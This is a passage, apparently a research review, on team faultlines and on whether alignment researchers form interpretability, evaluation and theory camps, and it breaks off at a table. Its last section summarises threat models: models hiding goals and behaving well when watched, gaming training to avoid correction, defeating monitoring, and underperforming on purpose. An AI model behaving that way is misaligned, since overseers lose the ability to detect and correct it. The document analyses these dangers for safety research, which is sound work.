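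A team can include several disciplines without much collaboration between them. Funders often favour cross-disciplinary applications, but the winners may go back to working separately once they have the grant. Basore, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Post-award grant collaboration*, therefore compared the disciplines on funded teams with the disciplines of the people who later wrote papers together. The same check would be useful for alignment groups. If each discipline publishes its own papers, a group could have a strong faultline and no arguments, because the two sides never need to agree on anything.

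*Transdisciplinary team science* looks at teams that try to combine their knowledge and the conceptual frameworks they develop to do so. A framework here is something people can point to, such as a diagram of the problem. It could help with a representational gap because the mathematician and the tester would each have to write down their definition of safety, and could then see that the two differ.

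*Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* reports that psychologists' positions on scientific questions were associated with what they researched and with their own cognitive traits. These associations were visible in their publication histories. Some of their disagreements may therefore persist as evidence accumulates, because they come from differences between the researchers that new data can't remove.

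In the simulations where people exchange arguments, one condition for a lasting split is that opinions already match an attribute. Psychologists seem to meet this condition, since their opinions match what they study.

None of this work estimates how much a disciplinary faultline harms a science team. To estimate this, researchers would have to record whether discipline coincides with other attributes, as well as how many disciplines a team includes.

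### When discipline coincides with something else

A discipline can become an identity even without differences in age or gender. Wudaru and Prencipe argue that people often define themselves through their professional expertise, so they take a different definition of the problem as a challenge to their competence. Their in-group is the function they came from, which may be outside the team. On this account, a lone mathematician among engineers could defend mathematics as stubbornly as a subgroup of four would, even though an analyst who ignores subgroups of one would find no faultline.

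Wudaru and Prencipe predict that representational gaps widen when people identify strongly with a group and narrow when they have close ties to particular colleagues. In a new team with no shared history, they expect researchers to identify more with their discipline than with the team. Bezrukova and colleagues found that a strong shared identity went with better performance, but they were describing identity with the team, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the prediction. Wudaru and Prencipe's article is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet tested their expectation about new teams.

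Discipline also often coincides with gender, age, nationality or status. In a small group, this can happen by chance. If a team of four mathematicians and four engineers has four women and four men, there are 70 ways to choose which four people are the women. In 2 of them, discipline and gender coincide perfectly, and in another 32, one discipline has three women and the other has one. So in nearly half of the cases, at least six of the eight people are on the same side whether you divide the team by discipline or by gender. If the two sides start eating lunch separately, you can tell which attribute is responsible only from where the remaining people, at most two, choose to sit.

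Across many groups, these accidents tend to cancel out, unless the pool of applicants is itself lopsided. If most of the engineers are men, for instance, every group will lean the same way. The study of 76 workgroups is more informative than most on this point because its two kinds of faultline were almost uncorrelated.

The overlap also changes how people in the group behave. They may notice a disciplinary division much sooner if it follows something as visible as age or gender, and they may also misread it. If the mathematicians are all older men and the engineers are all younger women, an engineer may reasonably hear a demand for a proof as condescension. The group then argues about respect as well as about what "safe" means. Polzer and colleagues found that nationality can sharpen a division in a similar way in teams spread across several sites.

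Differences in status complicate this further. In a theoretical article whose abstract appears on Social Science Space, professional identification and perceived equality between the professions both play a part in how multidisciplinary teams recognise and coordinate expertise. If an alignment group treats theory as the serious work and testing as a service to the theorists, the testers have to defend their standing as well as their methods, and a knowledge-based division becomes partly about resources.

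For the group of eight, much depends on whether the division is based on knowledge or identity. In Carton and Cummings' field study, teams did better with two knowledge-based subgroups than with one, and equal sizes helped. Two was the worst number of identity-based subgroups, and equal sizes made things worse. If all the mathematicians are men and all the engineers are women, the group could have both kinds of division, and researchers could not tell from its performance alone how much each contributed. They could separate the two effects by comparing it with groups that have two women and two men in each discipline, as 36 of the 70 possible arrangements do.

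## What the pooled evidence shows about conflict and performance

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. Faultline research needs one because individual studies have found that faultlines harm teams, help them or make no difference. But one early meta-analysis was later withdrawn by its authors, and some of its figures are still in circulation.

### The retracted meta-analysis

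*Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011) pooled 39 studies of 24,388 people in 4,366 teams. Teams with stronger faultlines had more task conflict (disagreement about the work) and more relationship conflict (personal friction). They were also less cohesive and less satisfied, and they performed worse. These links were stronger in laboratory studies than in field studies. The results clearly support Lau and Murnighan's theory.

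The authors then discovered errors that they thought might affect the conclusions. According to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*, Patel contacted the site himself about their plan to retract the paper, redo the calculations and resubmit it. The retraction means that nobody should rely on the published figures, but it doesn't show that faultlines are harmless, since correct calculations could have given a similar answer. At least one later summary of diversity research still lists the published correlations of −0.14 between faultlines and performance and −0.15 between faultlines and satisfaction, with a note about the retraction.

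A second article, *Group faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2012), reviewed the field a year later, and other researchers cite it as a meta-analysis. For example, *How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance through Subgroup Formation* (Zhang and Chen, 2023) credits it with finding that faultlines are generally bad for teams and that activated faultlines have stronger effects than dormant ones. But it is unclear whether the 2012 figures rest on the same data and calculations as the retracted paper. Until someone settles that, it is safer not to count them as separate evidence.

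The confusion affects a claim that matters for growing teams. *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity*, a review of faultline research on top management teams and boards of directors, reports that teams of more than six people have weaker faultlines than smaller teams. It attributes this finding to the 2012 review in one passage and to a 2024 meta-analysis in another. Even if the claim is right, it may reveal little about how united large teams are, because the lowest possible Fau score falls as a team grows.

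### The path from a possible split to worse performance

In 2024, Thatcher, Patel and two co-authors pooled 168 studies of 24,953 teams, nearly six times as many teams as in Thatcher and Patel's earlier analysis. Teams with stronger dormant faultlines had more conflict and were more likely to have activated faultlines, but dormant faultlines had no direct relationship with performance or satisfaction. They were linked to those outcomes indirectly, through activated faultlines, which went with more conflict, less information elaboration, worse performance and lower satisfaction.

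If that is right, a manager can't predict trouble from a list of who is on the team. It matters more whether members see themselves as divided.

Zhang and Chen tested a similar sequence with 96 studies. They distinguished surface-level faultlines, based on things like age, sex, education and length of service, from deep-level faultlines, based on things like personality, values and decision-making style. They also combined trust, cohesion, information sharing and the absence of conflict into a single outcome called interaction quality. Their pooled correlations, corrected for measurement error, were:

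| Relationship | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-level faultlines and perceived subgroups | 0.134 | 0.040 to 0.228 |
| Deep-level faultlines and perceived subgroups | 0.489 | 0.151 to 0.827 |
| Perceived subgroups and interaction quality | −0.321 | −0.497 to −0.245 |
| Interaction quality and performance | 0.334 | 0.261 to 0.409 |

The deep-level estimate comes from only three studies, so its interval is wide. The −0.497 in the third row is probably a misprint for −0.397, which would put the estimate in the middle of its interval, as in the other rows.

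The effect on performance shrinks at each step of the sequence. Zhang and Chen estimate the effect of the whole sequence at −0.015 for surface-level faultlines and −0.049 for deep-level ones. If performance scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, as IQ scores do, a team whose surface-level faultline is one standard deviation stronger than average would score about 0.2 points lower through this sequence. For a deep-level faultline, the loss would be about 0.7 points.

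Perceived subgroups have a much stronger relationship with performance. Zhang and Chen's estimates add up to −0.27, or about 4 points on the same scale, although more than half of that is a direct effect they could not distinguish from zero.

The two meta-analyses broadly agree. Both cover studies up to 2022, so they must share many of them, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than if they had drawn on separate studies.

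### What it means to hold activation constant

Mediation analysis splits the relationship between a dormant faultline and an outcome into two parts:

total = direct + (a × b)

Here a is the effect of the dormant faultline on activation, and b is the effect of activation on the outcome, so a × b is the indirect effect. The direct effect is the relationship between the dormant faultline and the outcome among teams with the same level of activation.

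The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. For surface-level faultlines and interaction quality, Zhang and Chen estimated an indirect effect of −0.055 and a direct effect of 0.042, which add up to −0.013. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the faultline has almost no effect. However, the direct effect was not distinguishable from zero, so this example shows how the effects could cancel but doesn't prove that they do.

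Thatcher and colleagues found that, with activation held constant, stronger dormant faultlines were associated with more information elaboration. The optimistic explanation is that people on the two sides of a faultline know different things and share what they know freely as long as nobody thinks in terms of sides.

Holding activation constant can make faultlines look beneficial even when they are not. Suppose that faultlines have no effect on information sharing, while good leaders encourage sharing and also keep members from seeing the team as subgroups. If a team's activation level is one point for a strong faultline plus one point for a poor leader, then teams that score 1 have either a strong faultline and a good leader or a weak faultline and a poor leader. Among these teams, those with strong faultlines share more information, but only because they have better leaders.

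Mediation analysis also can't establish whether members saw subgroups before they started to quarrel or only afterwards.

Zhang and Chen's comparison of statistical models also does not settle whether faultlines work only through perceived subgroups. When they removed all the direct effects, the simpler model fitted about as well as the fuller one. They reported that it fitted significantly better, but the change they give, a chi-squared of 4.17 with five degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5. We would expect this similarity in fit if faultlines had no direct effects, but also if those effects were too small for these data to detect.

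### Which attributes do the damage

Zhang and Chen then examined the 32 articles whose faultlines they could sort into four types. They separated social interaction (such as trust, cohesion and a lack of personal friction) from task interaction (such as information sharing, learning and a lack of disagreement about the work). The table gives the correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

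| Type of faultline | Typical attributes | Social interaction | Task interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-level social | Age, gender, race, nationality | −0.07 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.02) |
| Surface-level task | Education, function, length of service | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.28) |
| Deep-level social | Personality, values, attitudes | −0.13 (−0.24 to −0.03) | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.10) |
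| Deep-level task | Decision-making style, commitment to goals | −0.25 (−0.35 to −0.16) | −0.28 (−0.40 to −0.16) |

Splits by education and function were associated with better task interaction, and perceived subgroups did not explain the benefit. This supports the view that people expect colleagues with different training to see things differently. It also suggests that the student project teams that shared less information across educational specialties were atypical.

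A mathematician and an engineer who want the same thing from a project differ on a surface-level task attribute, and the expected effect is mildly helpful (second row). If they also disagree about what the project is for, they have a deep-level difference too, and the expected effect becomes harmful (fourth row). A threat model looks more like a deep-level task attribute, but the studies behind the fourth row measured things like decision-making style, so applying their result to threat models is a fairly large extrapolation.

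The task measure also counts disagreement about the work as poor interaction, so a group that argues a lot would score lower even if it reached better conclusions.

Thatcher and colleagues found a closer match between dormant and activated faultlines for demographic attributes. This is consistent with Zhang and Chen's finding that education and function barely affected whether members perceived subgroups, and with the link that Traylor and colleagues found between demographic diversity and social categorisation. It is harder to reconcile with Zhang and Chen's correlation of 0.489 for deep-level faultlines, but that figure comes from only three studies, so the apparent conflict may not be real. Research on deep-level faultlines is thin in general. *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity* reports that they account for 12% of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, or about 20 studies.

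Deep-level attributes take time to discover, so Zhang and Chen expected them to matter more in teams that had been together longer. They compared temporary teams, such as student teams and project teams lasting less than a year, with longer-lived ones. The correlation between surface-level faultlines and perceived subgroups was 0.254 in the temporary teams and 0.083 in the longer-lived ones. The correlation between deep-level faultlines and performance was 0.076 in the temporary teams and −0.130 in the longer-lived ones. These last two correlations differed significantly from each other, although neither differed significantly from zero.

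This suggests that colleagues stop noticing one another's age and start noticing one another's beliefs. It would support Lau and Murnighan's expectation that a dormant faultline weakens, but only for faultlines based on what people can see on the first day. However, surface-level faultlines had a slightly more negative relationship with interaction quality in the longer-lived teams. The comparison is also between different teams, with many students in one group and many employees in the other. Zhang and Chen acknowledge that it can't show whether any team's faultline grew or shrank.

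### Laboratories and boardrooms

Thatcher and colleagues found no overall relationship between dormant faultlines and performance, but they found a negative relationship in laboratory studies and in teams other than top management teams and boards. About 27% of their studies covered top management teams or boards, enough to hide a modest negative relationship in the other teams.

Laboratory results deserve some extra weight because experimenters can compare teams created with and without a faultline. But they usually create the faultline by making several attributes coincide, and then check that participants have noticed it. A faultline classed as dormant in such a study may therefore already be active. If so, the result is another sign that the harm comes from activation, and it is weak evidence about offices where nobody has noticed the faultline.

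*Upper Echelons Heterogeneity* attributes the result on top teams to power. If that is right, dormant faultlines would do more damage where members lack powerful positions or the team has no clear hierarchy. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Studies of executives often measure performance by the company's profitability, which also depends on competitors, interest rates and luck. A faultline could therefore harm the executives' work and still show almost no relationship with profit.

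Most of the studies of top management teams covered in *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity* report that faultlines harm financial performance, which doesn't match the pooled result. The review includes only articles in prominent journals, which may be more likely to publish clear findings, so the meta-analysis is probably the better guide on this point.

It is also hard to know how many separate moderators there are. A laboratory study can't include a real board, so comparing laboratory and field studies partly means comparing ordinary teams with executives. Wallrich and colleagues criticise earlier meta-analyses of diversity for testing such factors one at a time, often with very few results. In one meta-analysis, half the tests relied on 13 results or fewer. Wallrich and colleagues warn that false findings may well outnumber true ones under those conditions.

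An alignment research group is usually neither a board nor a laboratory team, so the result on boards suggests that a dormant faultline would do it some harm, and the result on laboratory teams suggests that the harm would be smaller than in an experiment.

### How large the effects are

Zhang and Chen found an average correlation between surface-level faultlines and performance of −0.039 in temporary teams and −0.004 in longer-lived ones, neither distinguishable from zero. The average correlations that Wallrich and colleagues found for demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were also small, each below 0.1. The amount of difference in a team and the way those differences line up are both, on average, very weak predictors of how well the team will perform.

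Even when the average effect is this small, effects can be larger in particular settings. Wallrich and colleagues found that diversity had a more positive relationship with performance when tasks were complex or required creativity, as in most research. Contrary to their expectations, the relationship varied little with how long a team had existed or how much its members depended on one another. The correlation was seldom substantial, even under favourable conditions.

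Differences between team members tend to affect how people work together more than they affect results. In a 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues, summarised by Wallrich and colleagues, differences in personality, values and culture had a correlation of 0.14 with conflict but only −0.01 with performance. Dormant faultlines show the same pattern, which raises the question of how much conflict harms a team.

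*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, pooled the research on four kinds of conflict: task, relationship, process (how to carry out the work) and status (members' standing in the team). All four were associated with worse performance on average.

Estimates of how task conflict relates to performance have changed repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues recount that a 2003 meta-analysis of 25 results found a correlation of −0.23, and its authors concluded that disagreement about the work was harmful. A 2012 update with 95 results put the correlation at −0.01. The two confidence intervals (−0.26 to −0.20 and −0.06 to 0.04) do not overlap. Confidence intervals mainly account for chance, and can't account for later researchers studying different kinds of team or asking different questions. The faultline estimates could change for the same reasons.

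Yuan and colleagues also found that the links between performance and both task and relationship conflict varied widely between settings. They depended partly on national culture, which aspect of performance researchers measured, and which conflict questionnaire they used. So a research group that argues more because of a faultline won't necessarily do worse research.

### When the same people report both sides of the relationship

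The strongest correlations in this literature are also the most exposed to bias. In the studies that Zhang and Chen pooled, team members rated both whether the team had subgroups and how well it worked together. Members of a team that has just lost its funding may report both subgroups and poor teamwork because morale is low, which would inflate the correlation.

A shared mood could by itself produce the pooled correlation of −0.32 between perceived subgroups and interaction quality. This would happen if bad mood had a correlation of 0.57 with reports of subgroups and −0.57 with reports of good interaction, and the two reports were otherwise unrelated, because the product of those correlations is −0.32. Mood probably doesn't explain all of the pooled correlation, but these data don't show how much it explains.

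Dormant faultlines don't have this problem because researchers compute them from members' attributes. Zhang and Chen also found that dormant faultlines had about the same relationship with performance for objective and subjective measures of performance. This makes the weak correlations more credible, but not the strong ones.

Asking about outcomes later partly addresses this problem. Tiede and colleagues did this in their survey of perceived subgroups and exhaustion, but some participants dropped out between the two rounds. Some of their teams also had only three members, so any split would leave someone alone.

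The averages also combine different things. Zhang and Chen pooled five ways of computing faultline strength, including Fau and the average silhouette width, which can give different results for the same team. They also treated perceived subgroups, coalitions and activated faultlines as one variable, which combines a behavior (forming coalitions) with a belief (that subgroups exist). In the 2024 meta-analysis, 38% of the studies used faultline scores that mixed different kinds of attribute, such as age and education, so those studies can't show which attribute was responsible.

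None of these pooled estimates is specific to research groups, let alone alignment groups. The closest result is from a 2015 Chinese-language meta-analysis, which Wallrich and colleagues summarise. It found a more positive relationship between demographic diversity and performance in executive teams and R&D teams than in other teams. But it measured how varied the teams were, so it can't show what happens in a research team when the differences coincide.

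## Whether alignment researchers form interpretability, evaluation and theory camps

Every large field has specialists, so alignment researchers don't form camps just because some of them study models' internals while others run tests or prove theorems. They form camps if they pass three tests:

1. The kind of work coincides with other attributes, such as training, employer or route into the field.
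2. People work mostly with others who do the same kind of work.
3. Beliefs about how AI could cause serious harm differ more between the kinds of work than within each one.

A field could divide by researchers' attributes without dividing by collaboration or beliefs. For example, all the interpretability researchers could be physicists at one company and still write most of their papers with evaluators. Some evidence exists on attributes and collaboration in alignment research, but much less than on bank teams or students. Evidence on beliefs has to come separately, from surveys and disputes about risk.

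### How many people do each kind of work

The most detailed map of the field is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025. It sorts about 800 papers and posts into roughly 70 research agendas and estimates how many full-time researchers work on most of them. Adding up the estimates gives these totals:

| Kind of work | Full-time researchers | People named |
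|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | About 380 to 930 | About 100 |
| Evaluations | At least 360 | About 85 |
| Theory | About 15 to 75, without agent foundations | About 40 |

These totals are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, gave no estimate for agent foundations, and probably counted some people twice. For example, the entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people. In a 2026 discussion, *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, one participant guessed that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work" of all kinds. Still, no plausible correction would make theory nearly as large as the other two.

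Interpretability, evaluation and theory also leave out much of the field. Arb Research estimates that at least 100 people build filters and monitors that catch harmful outputs, and that more than 500 "in some sense" adjust models' behaviour through training. The second group may be the largest in alignment.

Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, if nobody left, 31% of today's researchers would have joined in the last two years. These newcomers probably didn't spread evenly across research areas. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of 323 events in the field's history, includes yearly counts of papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. The count rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, while recorded events in agent foundations declined after 2021. If most newcomers went into interpretability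 and evaluations, researchers' joining dates now partly coincide with the kind of work they do, as happens when a small group hires several engineers at once. However, paper counts don't measure how many people work in an area, and machine learning as a whole grew quickly in those years.

### Employers and teams

At the largest employers, the kind of work often decides which team someone is on. These are the most relevant teams and projects that Arb Research lists at three companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body:

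| Employer | Interpretability | Evaluations | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability | Alignment Evals, Frontier Red Team | No team listed |
| Google DeepMind | Interpretability | Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, Loss of Control | Causal Incentives Working Group |
| OpenAI | Interpretability, within Safety Systems | Preparedness | No team listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Detecting deliberate underperformance from a model's internals | Capabilities, self-replication | Debate, asymptotic guarantees |

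Theorists at the UK institute try to prove that a safety process would succeed given enough data, training and computing power. Most other theorists work at small non-profits, in universities or alone, so an alignment theorist is unlikely to work alongside an interpretability researcher. The learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI, has about three full-time researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where agent foundations began, switched from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

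Employers divide interpretability researchers from evaluations researchers less clearly, because all four organisations do both kinds of work. At Anthropic, for example, the two groups share an employer but work on different teams. The smaller organisations are more specialised. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 24 new organisations in 2024, including interpretability companies such as Goodfire and Simplex, and evaluations and security organisations such as Palisade Research and Gray Swan. Many had between one and five people, who probably all did the same kind of work.

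Some teams don't fit the three categories. Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team runs alignment evaluations but also works on control, which means getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The company's Frontier Safety Risk Assessment team covers both threat models, which describe the dangers, and evaluations, which test for them. Researchers at the UK institute have used interpretability as part of evaluation, to check whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

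The boundary between theory and interpretability is also unclear. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tries to formalise explanations of what a neural network does, so that researchers can predict when an unusual input will lead to extreme behaviour. Arb Research classifies this work as theory. A participant in the *PSA* discussion called it "an ambitious, speculative version of interp" and objected that the original post counted ARC's researchers as working on alignment but not people who build on current interpretability methods. By that person's account, the distinction that matters to some members of the field is between long-range foundational work and anything involving today's models, which would put interpretability and evaluations in the same group.

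Researchers doing different kinds of work also tended to publish in different places, at least in 2022. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding AI alignment research* that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and applied work on the preprint server arXiv. A researcher who reads only one of them could miss most of the other side's work.

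### Training, gender and routes into the field

Nobody seems to have published figures on training or gender by kind of alignment work. This gap is serious because most faultline research is about such attributes. The older mathematicians and newer engineers in the worked examples were invented, and there is no evidence that theorists are older than evaluators or that either group has more women.

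Theorists and evaluators probably differ somewhat in training, since theory needs mathematics and evaluations need software. But a difference in averages doesn't show how completely attributes such as training and research area coincide. If 60% of theorists and 30% of evaluators had trained as mathematicians, the averages would differ a lot, yet many people in each group would share a background with people in the other.

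Fellowships could weaken or strengthen the divisions between camps. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, takes people into several kinds of work, so an alumnus who studies models' internals may know one who tests models. Having been through MATS would then be a cross-cutting attribute. The Dovetail fellowship recruits only for agent foundations, so its alumni share both a route into the field and a kind of work. Telling which pattern is more common would require published data on each cohort's backgrounds and its members' later work.

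### Who works on more than one thing

To tell whether researchers cluster by specialty, the share of their collaborators who do the same kind of work has to be compared with the share expected by chance, which depends on the size of each specialty. Suppose a field has 50 interpretability researchers, 45 evaluators and 5 theorists. If they chose collaborators at random, 49% of an interpretability researcher's collaborators would also do interpretability (49 of the other 99 people), but only 4% of a theorist's would do theory. If both found half their collaborators within their own specialty, the interpretability researcher's share would be about what chance predicts, while the theorist's would be about twelve times what chance predicts.

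The names in Arb Research's review can be used for a crude version of this test. The lists for interpretability, evaluations and theory include about 225 people. About 25 appear under more than one agenda, and all but three of those are listed under only one kind of work. Given the sizes of the lists, we would expect about nine to be listed under only one kind if people's agendas were unrelated to kind of work. The three exceptions are Joseph Bloom (interpretability and evaluations), Jacob Pfau (interpretability and theory) and Martín Soto (evaluations and theory). All three have worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the only employer in the table with a substantial programme in all three kinds of work.

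The lists exaggerate this separation. They give only a few names per agenda, to help readers find someone to talk to, so they often leave out a person's other work. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, for instance, is named only under interpretability, but he is also lead author on a study listed under evaluations, which measures how often one of Anthropic's models recognises that it is being tested. Arb Research also says that shared leaders and collaborators can be part of what defines an agenda, so some of the separation follows from the definition.

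The papers divide less cleanly. At least four appear under both interpretability and evaluations, including a benchmark for lie detectors and the UK institute's work on deliberate underperformance. None seems to appear under both theory and either of the other two. Theory researchers are therefore the most likely of the three groups to work mainly with each other, while interpretability and evaluations overlap.

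A commenter on *Toward safety case inspired basic research* sees more separation, and thinks technical safety approaches have developed "mostly in isolation with limited interaction". This is one person's view, and the commenter doesn't say which approaches are isolated from which.

### A study of safety and ethics

The largest study of who works with whom covers a neighbouring divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as bias in systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025.

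The researchers scored each paper by the share of its matched safety and ethics keywords that were about safety. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They scored authors the same way, based on their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking co-authors.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within a group. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the divide is structural and that a handful of brokers connect the two sides.

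The result about brokers is much weaker than it sounds. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write papers with many others, as in most sciences, and it would exist without any divide. The remaining five percentage points are statistically significant but small. The network's fragility has the same explanation, since removing the 50 best-connected authors lowered the figure to 13.2% with the real labels and 14.1% with shuffled ones.

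The 83.1% figure also needs careful interpretation, because 51.0% of authors in the network are mixed. It can't be the share of collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field, as Roytburg and Miller describe it. An author is pure safety only if all their papers are, and the same rule applies to ethics, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. If the network contained only pure authors, the within-group share would be 100%.

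The other figures show what probably happened. Among safety authors, 73.5% of collaborations are with other safety authors, and among ethics authors, 68.2% are with other ethics authors. For every link across the divide, there are therefore 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. If everyone is on one side or the other, the within-group share is:

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

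This matches the published figure, so the calculation must have assigned each mixed author to one community. Many of the people it counts in one community therefore have some record in both, though that record may be as slight as a single stray keyword.

If researchers in two groups of these sizes collaborated at random, about half of the links would fall within a group, so 83.1% is well above chance. But some of the excess arises because the labels come from the same papers as the links. Suppose two students write two safety papers together and nothing else. Both are labeled "safety" because of those papers, which then also count as evidence that safety researchers work with each other. Shuffling the labels can't correct for this, because it also breaks the connection between the labels and the papers. A better method would label each author in a pair using papers the other didn't work on,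 or something outside the papers, such as their department.

Roytburg and Miller's most convincing result is more modest. In the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. This result also depends on the labels, but it is consistent with a real, moderate separation.

None of this evidence measures divisions within alignment. Roytburg and Miller treat interpretability as part of safety, so an interpretability researcher who never speaks to an evaluator would count as well integrated into the safety community. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where most of the theory was in 2022, so their study barely includes theorists and can't show whether they work apart from everyone else.

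### Sorting papers by their words

Kirchner and colleagues did look inside alignment, using the text of papers instead of their authors. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar lists, and a standard algorithm called k-means then divided the texts into clusters. The researchers named the five clusters after looking at who wrote most in each:

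| Cluster | Subject |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it |

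Theory is recognisable here as the alignment foundations cluster, but neither interpretability nor evaluations has its own cluster. The clustering may be too early to show them, since both fields grew greatly after 2022.

The most prolific authors mostly differed from cluster to cluster, even though the model did not use authors' names. Listing the top five authors in each of the five clusters gives 25 places, filled by 21 people. Nineteen of them are on only one list. Paul Christiano is on two and Stuart Armstrong is on four, with 154 articles on foundations and 54 on value alignment among his total. Arb Research's lists show a similar pattern, with most people working in one area and a few working across many.

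K-means produces as many clusters as the analyst requests, whether or not there are gaps between them, so the five clusters don't prove that the field has five parts. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of five was partly subjective, and they describe the transition between forum posts and arXiv papers as smooth. They also warn that two texts can be similar without sharing a method or a research agenda. When Arb Research tried automated clustering for its 2025 review, the results weren't very good, and its staff sorted the papers by hand.

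### Co-authorship within AI safety

*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship in AI safety. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that practitioners regard as important, written by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Within it, university and company authors form distinct clusters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more inward-looking than universities, although each produces more papers than any institution outside the three.

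The visible division is by type of employer. The students didn't test for a division by kind of work, so the two divisions could coincide or cut across each other. If company interpretability researchers co-author mainly with company evaluators, the employer is bringing together people who do different kinds of work. If members of each company team co-author only with each other, the network could contain smaller clusters that a map coloured by employer would not show.

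The students also found that people with several affiliations often connect other researchers in the network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors with the highest betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. This is partly unavoidable, because someone with only one paper in the collection has a betweenness of zero, as all of their co-authors are already linked through that paper. People whose affiliation changes between papers must have at least two papers, so they can score above zero.

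Readers of the post objected that 200 papers is a small sample, and one pointed out that MATS alone has contributed to about 185. Fellowships also use mentors from companies and universities, and fellows may list their university as their affiliation. This could make universities look more central than they are and hide links that a shared programme creates between kinds of work.

No published study of co-authorship or citations seems to have tested whether alignment researchers divide into interpretability, evaluation and theory camps. Someone could label the papers in Arb Research's review by kind of work, and label each author using papers other than the one that links them to a colleague. They could then check whether co-authors share a label more often than they would if the labels were shuffled. Theory would be hard to judge this way. Most Alignment Forum posts in Kirchner and colleagues'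 collection had a single author, partly because the site didn't let all users add co-authors until 2019. A theorist who discusses every idea with an evaluator and then posts alone would look isolated, so the study would also need to count acknowledgements, comments and citations.

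## How threat models differ across and within the three kinds of work

The third test for camps is whether threat models differ more between the three kinds of work than within them. This is plausible, because each kind of work looks most urgent under a particular threat model. But nobody seems to have published a survey that breaks threat models down by kind of alignment work, and several well-documented disputes about the danger don't divide researchers by the kind of work they do.

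### The threat model behind each kind of work

Interpretability matters most if a model can have goals that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose a model has a goal its developers don't share, and knows they will retrain it if they find out. It then has a reason to behave well whenever they are watching, so tests of its behaviour can't distinguish it from a harmless model. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made this case in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of interviews with 17 AI safety experts. He considers deception the main danger to test for. Changing the training process may greatly affect the chance of producing a deceptive model, but researchers don't know whether a given change would raise or lower it. He thinks they need to look inside the model to find out. "It's hard to imagine succeeding without it, unless we just get lucky," he said of interpretability.

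Evaluations matter most if the danger comes from abilities or tendencies that nobody has measured. "Many doom stories start with people underestimating what the model can do," Ajeya Cotra told FAR.AI. She hoped developers would learn from tests of earlier models that a future model would be dangerous. Those tests might show that "the trend line from GPT-4 is headed toward danger at GPT-7", which would leave time to improve security and warn the government.

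Theory matters most if today's methods stop working on AI that far exceeds human ability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects modern machine learning to lead to "severe misalignment if scaled up" far enough. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director, Paul Christiano, estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

His argument starts from the fact that models already take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks. Developers respond by penalising bad behaviour in training. A model might then learn to behave well, or it might learn to avoid the penalty, which gives it a reason to stop people from noticing or correcting what it does. A sufficiently powerful model could succeed.

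Christiano also explains why today's methods might all fail at about the same time. Attempts to shape what a model learns will fail if every very capable model ends up gaming its training. Monitoring will fail once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem but might leave developers with no good response.

These threat models overlap a good deal. Christiano worries about hidden goals too, since a model whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would try to look aligned in every test. He and Hubinger differ more over which tools could deal with the problem. Each kind of work can also serve the other threat models, as these examples show. Most of the examples come from Christiano or from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

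| Kind of work | If the danger is hidden goals | If the danger is unmeasured abilities | If the danger is methods that stop working |
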